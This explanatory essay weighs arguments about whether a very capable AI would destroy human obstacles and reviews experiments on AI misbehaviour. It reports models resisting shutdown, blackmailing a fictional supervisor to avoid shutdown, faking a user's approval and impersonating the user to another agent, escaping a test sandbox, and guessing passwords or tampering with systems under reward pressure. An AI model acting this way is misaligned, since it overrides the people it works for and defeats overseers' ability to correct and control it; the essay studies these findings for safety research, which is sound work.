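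In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) thinks each side has good reasons for its main claim. Yudkowsky and Soares have thought about superintelligence for decades and conclude that it will be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough. Most people who study language models have tested their methods on real systems and conclude that those methods work well enough now and may continue to.

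In Byrnes's deliberately simplified account, each camp infers that the other must have made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say exactly when or how the good behaviour of language models will stop mattering, but they don't think they need to, just as one can know that an ice cube in warm water will melt without knowing how many seconds it will take. Researchers who work on language models read these arguments, can't connect them to the systems they know, and dismiss them as armchair theory.

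Byrnes criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for treating the misbehaviour of current models as direct evidence that nobody knows how to make AI safe. Models are nice in some situations and hostile or strange in others, which suggests that future systems might turn against people, but not that they definitely will. Carlsmith similarly objects that anyone who learns from the cases where a model behaves badly should also learn from those where it behaves well.

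Byrnes criticizes the other camp for expecting language models to learn without limit while rarely explaining how they would decide what to keep. He expects their niceness to wear away at that step. His critics' attempt to fill this gap, by continuing to train the models' character, is still only a proposal.

Byrnes reconciles the two claims by saying that language models will never become superintelligent, so the evidence about them and the argument about superintelligence concern different machines. The 2026 proofs weaken this explanation. If language models do become superintelligent, both claims will apply to the same machines, and at least one claim will be wrong.

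## Destroying an obstacle compared with avoiding, paying or ignoring it

Even if Byrnes is right and someone builds a very capable agent that gives people little or no weight, the agent would destroy an obstacle only if that were its best option. In the road example so far, demolition has been certain to work. In practice, the police might seize the agent's bulldozers, or the neighbours might tear up the finished road in revenge.

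### A 2% chance of failure

Suppose a failed demolition leaves the agent with no road, which it values at 0. If q is the chance of failure, demolition is worth 99 × (1 − q) and the detour is worth 97, so the detour is better whenever q is more than 2/99, or about 2%. In that case, even an agent that doesn't care whether the household lives or dies will leave them alone.

More generally, let D be the value of successful destruction, F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of the best alternative. Destruction is the best option only if:

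q < (D − B) / (D − F)

The top of the fraction is what the agent gains by successfully destroying the obstacle instead of taking its next best option, and the bottom is the difference in value between success and failure. If the police would only delay the agent and it could still build a late detour worth 90, it would accept a risk of failure up to 2/9, or about 22%. If they would also tear up its other roads, making failure worth −100, the limit would be 2/199, or about 1%.

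The same comparison determines what the agent would pay the household to leave. At the current price, buying them out is worth 95, so the agent prefers the detour. If a cliff rules out the detour and demolition has a 10% chance of failure, demolition is worth 89.1, and the agent would rather buy the house, giving up as much as 10.9 points to do so. If demolition couldn't fail, the agent would give up at most 1 point. An indifferent agent will therefore offer the household a good price only if attacking them is risky, even if they value their home just as highly in both cases.

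Greater capability makes failure less likely, but it also improves the alternatives to demolition. Suppose better engineering cuts the agent's losses from each method to a hundredth of their former size, so that demolition is worth 99.99 and the detour 99.97. The agent will then choose demolition only if the chance of failure is below about 0.02%. Greater capability therefore makes the agent more dangerous if the chance of failure falls faster than this limit, and less dangerous if it falls more slowly.

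When the alternatives to demolition are better, even a little concern for people is more likely to change what the agent does. If it loses 0.01 points per death, the original agent would have demolished a house with four people inside. With the improved methods, the four deaths lower demolition's score to 99.95, so the agent builds the detour. But an agent with no concern for the people and no chance of failing will still demolish the house and kill them to gain 0.02 points.

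### Carlsmith's account of incentives

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and that he did so himself in earlier work. He compares an AI's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power in ways people didn't intend, with its best option that isn't rogue. An earlier version of his account, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists five things that affect the choice in the case of world takeover:

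- how much the AI values its best harmless option;
- how much it values what it would have after a successful takeover;
- how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way;
- how likely it is to succeed;
- how much it dislikes trying and failing.

The value of success depends on how much the agent would have afterward. Carlsmith points out that someone might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want it if taking it over meant reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI that needed the help of other AI systems would also have to share the result. Suppose the whole world is worth 100 to it and its best harmless option is worth 40. If it needed three partners and the four of them split the world equally, it would get 25, so it would do better to take the harmless option.

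An agent's other goals can also make a harmless option more attractive. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you want to spend the next week with your family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let you check and recheck that the paperclip exists, but you would have to leave your family for a month of hacking and building. You might reasonably stay at home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

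Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid most of these complications by assuming an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly has to consider failure, and if it dislikes one way of taking over, it can probably find another. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough for it to go ahead. Bostrom's AI that takes over the world to make sure of a paperclip is an example, and Carlsmith says its silliness shows how little the AI is supposed to lose by taking over.

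He finds it disturbingly plausible that very rapid progress would put the first superintelligence in this position. But he doesn't think it's obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve computer security and monitor the superintelligence. People would then depend on those systems too, and would be in serious trouble if the systems joined the superintelligence or stopped following instructions.

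If Carlsmith is right, people can make an agent safer by changing its options as well as its motives, just as they prevent theft by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. The two methods reinforce each other. If the road agent gives no weight to the household's lives, it builds the detour when demolition has more than about a 2% chance of failure. If it also loses 1 point for killing them, successful demolition is worth 98 points, and a 1.1% chance of failure is enough to make it choose the detour.

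### A reason to do one thing rather than another

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action helps with a goal only in comparison with some other action. He imagines a man called Brett who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, almost whatever he wants. This is a reason to avoid Brett only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, the road agent has a strong reason to demolish the house rather than build no road, since 99 is far more than 0, but only a weak reason to demolish it rather than build the detour.

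Sharadin disputes the claim that a superintelligent agent with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Acquiring that much would help with nearly any goal more than acquiring nothing, but often no more than acquiring a moderate amount. For example, a person with a dollar is as likely to be able to buy a stick of gum as a person with a million. Sharadin suggests that people could even give every agent a basic income, so that no agent had to choose between extreme resources and none. He doesn't recommend this as a safety policy, but he thinks that if a basic income could remove a danger, it isn't the danger Bostrom described.

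Sharadin accepts that having extreme resources might help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, but he denies that trying to get them would necessarily help. Getting extreme resources is harder than getting moderate ones, and the attempt can fail in more disastrous ways. He doesn't specifically discuss disempowering people, but if an agent could get extreme resources only by doing that, people's resistance would be another reason to settle for less.

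Sharadin's argument works less well when the size of the success matters. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible may prefer a 50% chance of a trillion digits to a guaranteed billion, even though the gamble is much more likely to leave it with nothing. The difficulties he describes would also deter a superintelligence less than they would deter anyone else.

### One part in a billion

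The most detailed dispute about how much an AI would gain by killing everyone is in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Paul Christiano objects that Soares doesn't estimate the gain, and guesses that it is between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the resources the AI could otherwise have.

For an AI, the main disadvantage of sparing humans is delay. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable might delay it by about a month. Christiano considers the energy in living things negligible by comparison. He also doubts that a very powerful AI would need to kill people for its own security, because it could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from them to much less than one in a billion.

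He argues that the AI has so little to gain that even a tiny preference for people being alive or dead would decide what it does. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend more than that on many things it barely cares about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that probably don't exist. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI wouldn't care even that much.

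Soares replies that his post is about an AI with no concern for people, whereas Christiano's argument assumes it has some. An AI with none would still have a reason to pursue a gain of one part in a trillion. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doesn't think this would necessarily save anyone. People who set out to preserve nature might also change it, for example to stop wild animals suffering. An AI might similarly replace humanity with a version it liked better, which Soares would count as killing us.

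One participant answers that an AI could have reasons to spare people without caring about them, such as trade, scientific interest, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react. These reasons needn't be strong. If sparing people takes one part in a billion of an AI's resources, a one-in-a-million chance that they will later be worth a thousandth of its resources offsets that. But by the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance that people will build a rival that takes a thousandth of its resources would be just as good a reason to kill them.

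Soares thinks killing people would be the easiest way to prevent such a rival, but other commenters suggest precautions that would use fewer resources. The AI could take away people's computer chips, or it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, which one participant thinks would use little energy compared with keeping the person alive. It could also destroy all modern technology, but this might kill billions of people anyway, because most people depend on it for food.

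Christiano's fractions can make it seem that an AI would need to care less about people to spare them than it actually would. If an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, one part in a billion is a whole galaxy. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would spare people only if it valued their survival more than everything it could do with that galaxy. This is the swamping problem again. An AI whose utility levelled off as it gained resources, like the bounded road agent, would lose very little utility by giving up the galaxy.

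### Likelier reasons for mass death

Christiano does expect that a takeover could kill billions of people, but he thinks indifference combined with a desire for resources is a less likely cause than any of three others:

- *War between AI systems.* A delay of a few days hardly matters to AI systems as a whole, but it could decide which of them wins. One of them might therefore seize what people need to live. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover.
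- *A takeover by weak systems.* They might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or they might have no other way to make sure that people couldn't stop them.
- *Preferences about something other than total resources.* An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or simply dislike humans.

In a war or an insecure takeover, the AI is dangerous because its alternatives are bad. Suppose a rival is also building a road and will probably finish first if the road agent takes the detour. The detour's value then drops to 40, so the agent will demolish the house even if the chance of failure is as high as 59%. A stronger agent with no rivals could wait. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

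The probabilities in the thread are rough. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone in that case, which together imply a one-in-three chance of extinction given a takeover. When another commenter asked why his 50% estimate was so high, he said he was now closer to a third. He later edited his comment to give about a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

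His reasons for expecting survivors include trade and the possibility that AI systems would be slightly kind, but he says it would be insane to rely on these reasons. A later post, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, presents the same general view that a large fraction of people would die but extinction is unlikely. All of these estimates are guesses about what would follow a takeover, and they don't cover how likely a takeover is.

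### Why rational parties sometimes fight

Two parties can have a reason to avoid a war even if neither cares about the other. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. The parties are competing for a stock of resources. If they fight, the winner takes everything that survives, but the war destroys a fraction d. If the AI's chance of winning is p, the two sides can expect:

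AI: p(1 − d)

People: (1 − p)(1 − d)

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war against people, and the war would destroy 20% of the resources. By fighting, the AI can expect an average of 72% of the original resources and people can expect 8%. Any agreement that gives people between 8% and 28% is therefore better for both sides than war, because they can share what the war would have destroyed.

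But a deal that is better than war can still be terrible for people. If the AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1% of the resources, it would never concede more than about 0.2% of them. Christiano thinks people would need far less than that share of everything the AI might one day control, but 0.2% of what is on Earth today wouldn't keep many people alive.

Goldstein gives two main reasons why the parties might fight anyway. First, they may disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance and people think they have a 50% chance, the AI wants at least 72% of the resources and people want at least 40%. Those shares add up to 112%, so no agreement can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because there has never been a war of this kind, and because an AI's test scores are weak evidence of its chance of winning one. Both sides may also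 bluff, and some people may refuse to believe that AI systems could disobey.

The second is that one side may not be able to trust the other to keep the agreement, especially if the balance of power is changing. Suppose there is one new unit of resources to divide each year, and people have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. A war this year would destroy 20% of both years' units and give the rest to the winner, so people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 units by fighting now. If they wait, they can get at most 1.28 units, even if the AI gives them everything this year, because it won't let them have more than 0.28 next year. They do better by attacking now, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first.

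Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift in power of this sort. Goldstein thinks AI systems could cause larger and more sudden shifts as they improve. Some agreements would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be in a weaker position in every later negotiation, so it might refuse it even if it had no other conflict with people.

A war between people and AI systems might be hard to limit once it had started. Human armies sometimes spare each other's civilians because each side has civilians to protect. AI systems may have none, so people would have nothing comparable to offer in return for the safety of their own. Data centres may also be in or near cities, so people might not be able to attack them without killing human civilians.

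Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that both sides gain more from peace. But he restricts his argument to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. The model is of little use for predicting what a much stronger AI would do, because that AI would have almost nothing to lose by fighting, much as a person has almost nothing to lose by stepping on an anthill.

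### Trade with weaker parties

Katja Grace's 2023 essay "We Don't Trade With Ants" disputes the argument, sometimes made, that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes and mending things in hard-to-reach places. People can't get this work by force, but they could trade a little food for it. Grace thinks the main obstacle is that people and ants can't communicate, which wouldn't be true of people and AI systems.

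Soares wrote his post partly in reply to her. He points out that people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful to them. He thinks the number of cows might collapse, as the number of horses did, if people learn to grow good meat in factories. He expects an AI to replace people in the same way, perhaps with drones that need no payment.

Suppose a worker uses 10 units of resources a year and produces 12 units of value for an AI. The AI gains 2 units by keeping the worker alive, which is better than killing them and leaving the resources unused. But if a machine could turn the same 10 units into 50, the AI would gain 40 units a year with the machine instead of 2 with the worker. Moving the worker elsewhere wouldn't change this, because the AI could put a machine there too.

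Replacing people can still be risky. If the worker's allies would make the AI lose 1,000 units after a failed attempt, it would keep trading unless its chance of failure was below about 3.7%. But Soares thinks the AI might kill people even before it had a replacement, to stop them from building a rival.

One commenter thinks Soares's argument works only for a single AI that controls the world. If there were several, some might gain by trading with people or siding with them, and people would have AI tools of their own. Another replies that AI systems could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out. A third points out that European colonial powers fought each other constantly, but this didn't save the people they colonised.

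## What AI systems have done when something blocked their task

Researchers have put obstacles in front of real AI systems, most often by threatening to switch a system off before it could finish its task. None of these systems was a superintelligence, and Byrnes thinks the behaviour of current models is weak evidence of how one would behave. The experiments can still test individual premises of the argument.

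### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

In the most thorough of these experiments, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. After each problem, a model ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

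Resistance usually fell sharply when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. It dropped to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, but in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

This experiment builds in a version of premise 4, because shutdown would stop a model from finishing the task. It provides no evidence about premise 3, because a model that got round the shutdown harmed nobody. Thorstad gives this lack of significant harm as the first of his four reasons for caution. His second is that this is one study of one task. His third is that the problem lies mostly with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky, and that the results for the other twelve models could even count against the idea that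 resistance is widespread. His fourth is that other researchers eliminated the resistance by giving clearer instructions.

The third reason is weaker than the others, because Grok 4 stands out only in the runs where the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and people who deploy an AI system won't always think to include it.

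### Survival or an unfinished task

The other researchers were Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who ran a similar experiment in 2025 for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They mainly tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions:

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
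| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than it is, because any response except immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure. A model that tried to hand in its answers early failed by this standard, although it might then have shut down without protest. In the last three versions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time, in 500 runs each. This doesn't prove that the models would never resist, since a thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind's researchers also say that resistance might well return in a modified version of the test.

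The researchers conclude that Gemini was confused about its priorities, because it had been told both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also wondered whether dealing with the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gemini complied every time it was threatened with being wiped and replaced, although this threat should have made it resist more if it had been trying to survive.

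A commenter objected that this misses what is interesting about the experiment. The commenter argued that the models worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, and stopped acting on this only because they cared more about an explicit instruction. Nobody, on this view, can write such an instruction for every harmful thing that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that a model might resist because shutdown would stop its current task, or because training has made it inclined to preserve itself in general. He thinks the first explanation is enough to account for the results. The commenter saw no real difference, since a model that thought harder would notice that avoiding shutdown helps with many other tasks too.

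The first explanation is enough to raise the concern about obstacles, since the road agent has no desire to survive either. But the clearer instructions worked like the penalty that makes the road agent build a detour. The models could still identify the advantage of resisting, but something else outweighed it. The maths task also does not seem to have been a settled goal in the sense that Clark's override argument requires, because a sentence about priorities was enough to make the models give it up. Clark accepts that people disagree about how many current systems have settled goals.

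### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues tested what models would do when a person obstructed them. In the best-known case, as Thorstad describes it, they gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a more contrived scenario, models let a fictional executive die.

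In the blackmail case, the model clearly treated a person as an obstacle, but this doesn't support premise 5 as it stands. Claude 4 had a way to change the supervisor's mind and used it, which in Clark's terms is influence rather than removal. The lethal scenario comes closer to the argument's conclusion. It also bears directly on premise 3, since a model that gave enough weight to the executive's life would have protected it.

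The main weakness of both scenarios is that someone wrote them to make harm possible. The emails contained little besides a threat, a deadline and a secret the model could use to remove the threat. A model trained on human writing may recognise the start of a familiar story and continue it. Gemini's suspicions about the maths task also suggest that models often notice when a situation is artificial. The rate of blackmail in such a test is therefore not an estimate of how often models would blackmail anyone at work, though the blackmail does show that their training had not ruled it out.

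Carlsmith (2025) looked at what models were trying to achieve when they deceived people or resisted shutdown. Their goals were mostly easy to understand, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing the task, though he allows that some models may have acquired a drive to survive. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model acting against people in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. This is somewhat reassuring about their prediction, but less so about obstacles, because an agent could also destroy obstacles in pursuit of an ordinary goal such as finishing a road.

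### Destructive acts in ordinary work

AI companies publish system cards, which describe what a new model can do and how it behaved in testing. These cards cover more ordinary situations, such as a programming task where the quickest solution is to delete something that belongs to someone else.

On the companies' own tests, destructive behaviour has become much rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one test of destructive actions 25.0% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for the more capable Mythos Preview. OpenAI tests whether a model will exceed its permissions when faced with a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI says that Astra is also significantly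 less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic workplace settings.

These figures are evidence against the idea that greater capability by itself makes a system more ruthless. But companies work to reduce the failures they measure, so a falling rate on a test mostly shows that training can teach restraint when little is at stake. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

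Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives the most detail about real use. Anthropic monitors what its models do inside the company, and in fewer than 0.01% of completions it found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions to achieve some version of what a user wanted. In one case, an experiment needed computing power that another job was using. Deleting that job required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user. In another case, a second AI agent refused to post a review without direct orders from a person, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent and instructed it while posing as the user. An automatic safeguard blocked that attempt.

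In both cases, the model was blocked because it lacked a person's approval, and it faked the approval instead of asking for it. That looks like Clark's prediction that an agent may leave people formally in charge while weakening their power to object, though on a tiny scale and for an assigned task. A rate below one in 10,000 is low, but an organisation whose agents produced a million completions a day could still see up to 100 such cases daily.

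In a similar case, an outside tester confined Fable 5.1 to a restricted environment, and in one of thousands of trials the model used a flaw in that environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Older records show that Fable 5 had done the same. Neither model hid what it was doing or changed anything outside the test, and Anthropic rates the incident low in severity. It adds that models without clear instructions about a task's boundaries will use every tool they have, sometimes in surprising ways.

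Anthropic's monitoring found no openly malicious acts and no long-term plans to deceive people or escape oversight. This is useful evidence against the most alarming reading of these incidents, but Anthropic gives reasons not to rely on it heavily. Outside testers, rather than Anthropic's own evaluations, caught several recent incidents. Its automated tests include few very long tasks or tasks with many agents. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models it has tested at completing a hidden side task without detection. That model was Anthropic's most capable until the November upgrade described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

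### A login screen without a password

The same system card gives an unusually clear example of training that taught a model to get past an obstacle. During reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 practised carrying out tasks on a computer screen. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login page, but the instructions didn't include a password. The model earned nothing if it gave up, but it could finish the task and earn the reward by guessing a common password or finding some other way in.

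Anthropic then built a new test with login pages that the model had not seen in training. All of Anthropic's released models tried to guess the password in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the system in more serious ways. The company audited its computer-use tasks, found that about half either rewarded some kind of cheating or made it easy, and removed those tasks from future training. Its earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the ways to cheat.

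This supports part of Byrnes's account of how rewarding a model for succeeding by any means could erode its scruples. Nobody intended to teach the model to break into anything, and the habit carried over to situations it hadn't practised. But the effect wasn't general. On a large family of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The model may also have taken the password page for part of the exercise, so the test is only indirect evidence of how it would treat a person who refused to let it through.

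### Whether stated preferences fit together

Premise 1 is that the agent is coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of possible states of the world. The 500 states included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers.

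The larger models' preferences were orderly. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the university recruit's, compared with the 25% expected if a model answered by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

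The models' preferences bear on premise 3. They gave weight to people, though very unevenly. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

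Models often valued lives on a logarithmic curve, where saving 100 people instead of 10 is worth as much as saving 10 million instead of 1 million. An agent that acted on these values would give each person less weight the more people were at risk, so a goal whose value didn't level off in this way could eventually outweigh its concern for them.

*Utility Engineering* relies mainly on what models say they prefer, so it largely leaves open whether they act on those preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and finds that a single ranking correctly predicts 94.4% of choices held back for checking. But its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that a model's stated preferences may not motivate it.

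Two other papers question whether even the stated preferences are coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) rewrites each of 100 statements to make a single valued feature weaker or stronger, in seven steps. If a model valued that feature, it should choose the statement more often each time the feature gets stronger. The results cast doubt on whether models have coherent values that extend to new cases, rather than a fixed list of answers that happens to fit a formula.

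*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test than counting cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and its inconsistencies are random noise, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this rule too often for noise to explain. The models' choices are easier to predict if one assumes that each model has several rankings.

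These findings are compatible, because one ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still be systematically wrong about the rest. Together they suggest that current models are partly coherent. That isn't enough to establish premise 1, but it isn't very reassuring either, because an agent with inconsistent preferences about other things could still consistently prefer destroying an obstacle to going around it.

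### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Researchers can also measure coherence by asking whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from consistently aiming at the wrong answer, and variance is the part that comes from giving different answers on different attempts:

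error = bias² + variance

They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when every failure is the same, to 1, when the failures have nothing in common. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their failures became. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but even on the same question, a model's errors were more erratic when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although it was right about as often. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step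 by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models were made larger, they improved faster at identifying where to go than at following a steady path there.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, current methods are less likely to produce the ruthless agent of premise 1 than people on both sides of the argument often suppose, and systems that aren't pursuing any goal might do a great deal of harm.

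Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, can rise even when the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model's error is 20, split equally between bias and variance, and a large model's is 5, with 1 from bias and 4 from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although variance falls from 10 to 4 and bias from 10 to 1. The measure also doesn't assess preferences. A road-building agent that demolished every occupied house on its route, but built roads of unpredictable width, would look highly incoherent on a test of road width. Averaging several attempts at a question made the models' answers more consistent, so some of the inconsistency can be removed. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as demolishing a house can't be repeated and averaged.

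Hägele and colleagues point out the most important limit of their results. Their tasks had right answers, and they don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that greater capability would remove the other sources of error and leave models that consistently pursue the wrong target. The models' behavior at Anthropic's login screens looks more like that than like inconsistent errors, since every released model tried to guess the password every time.
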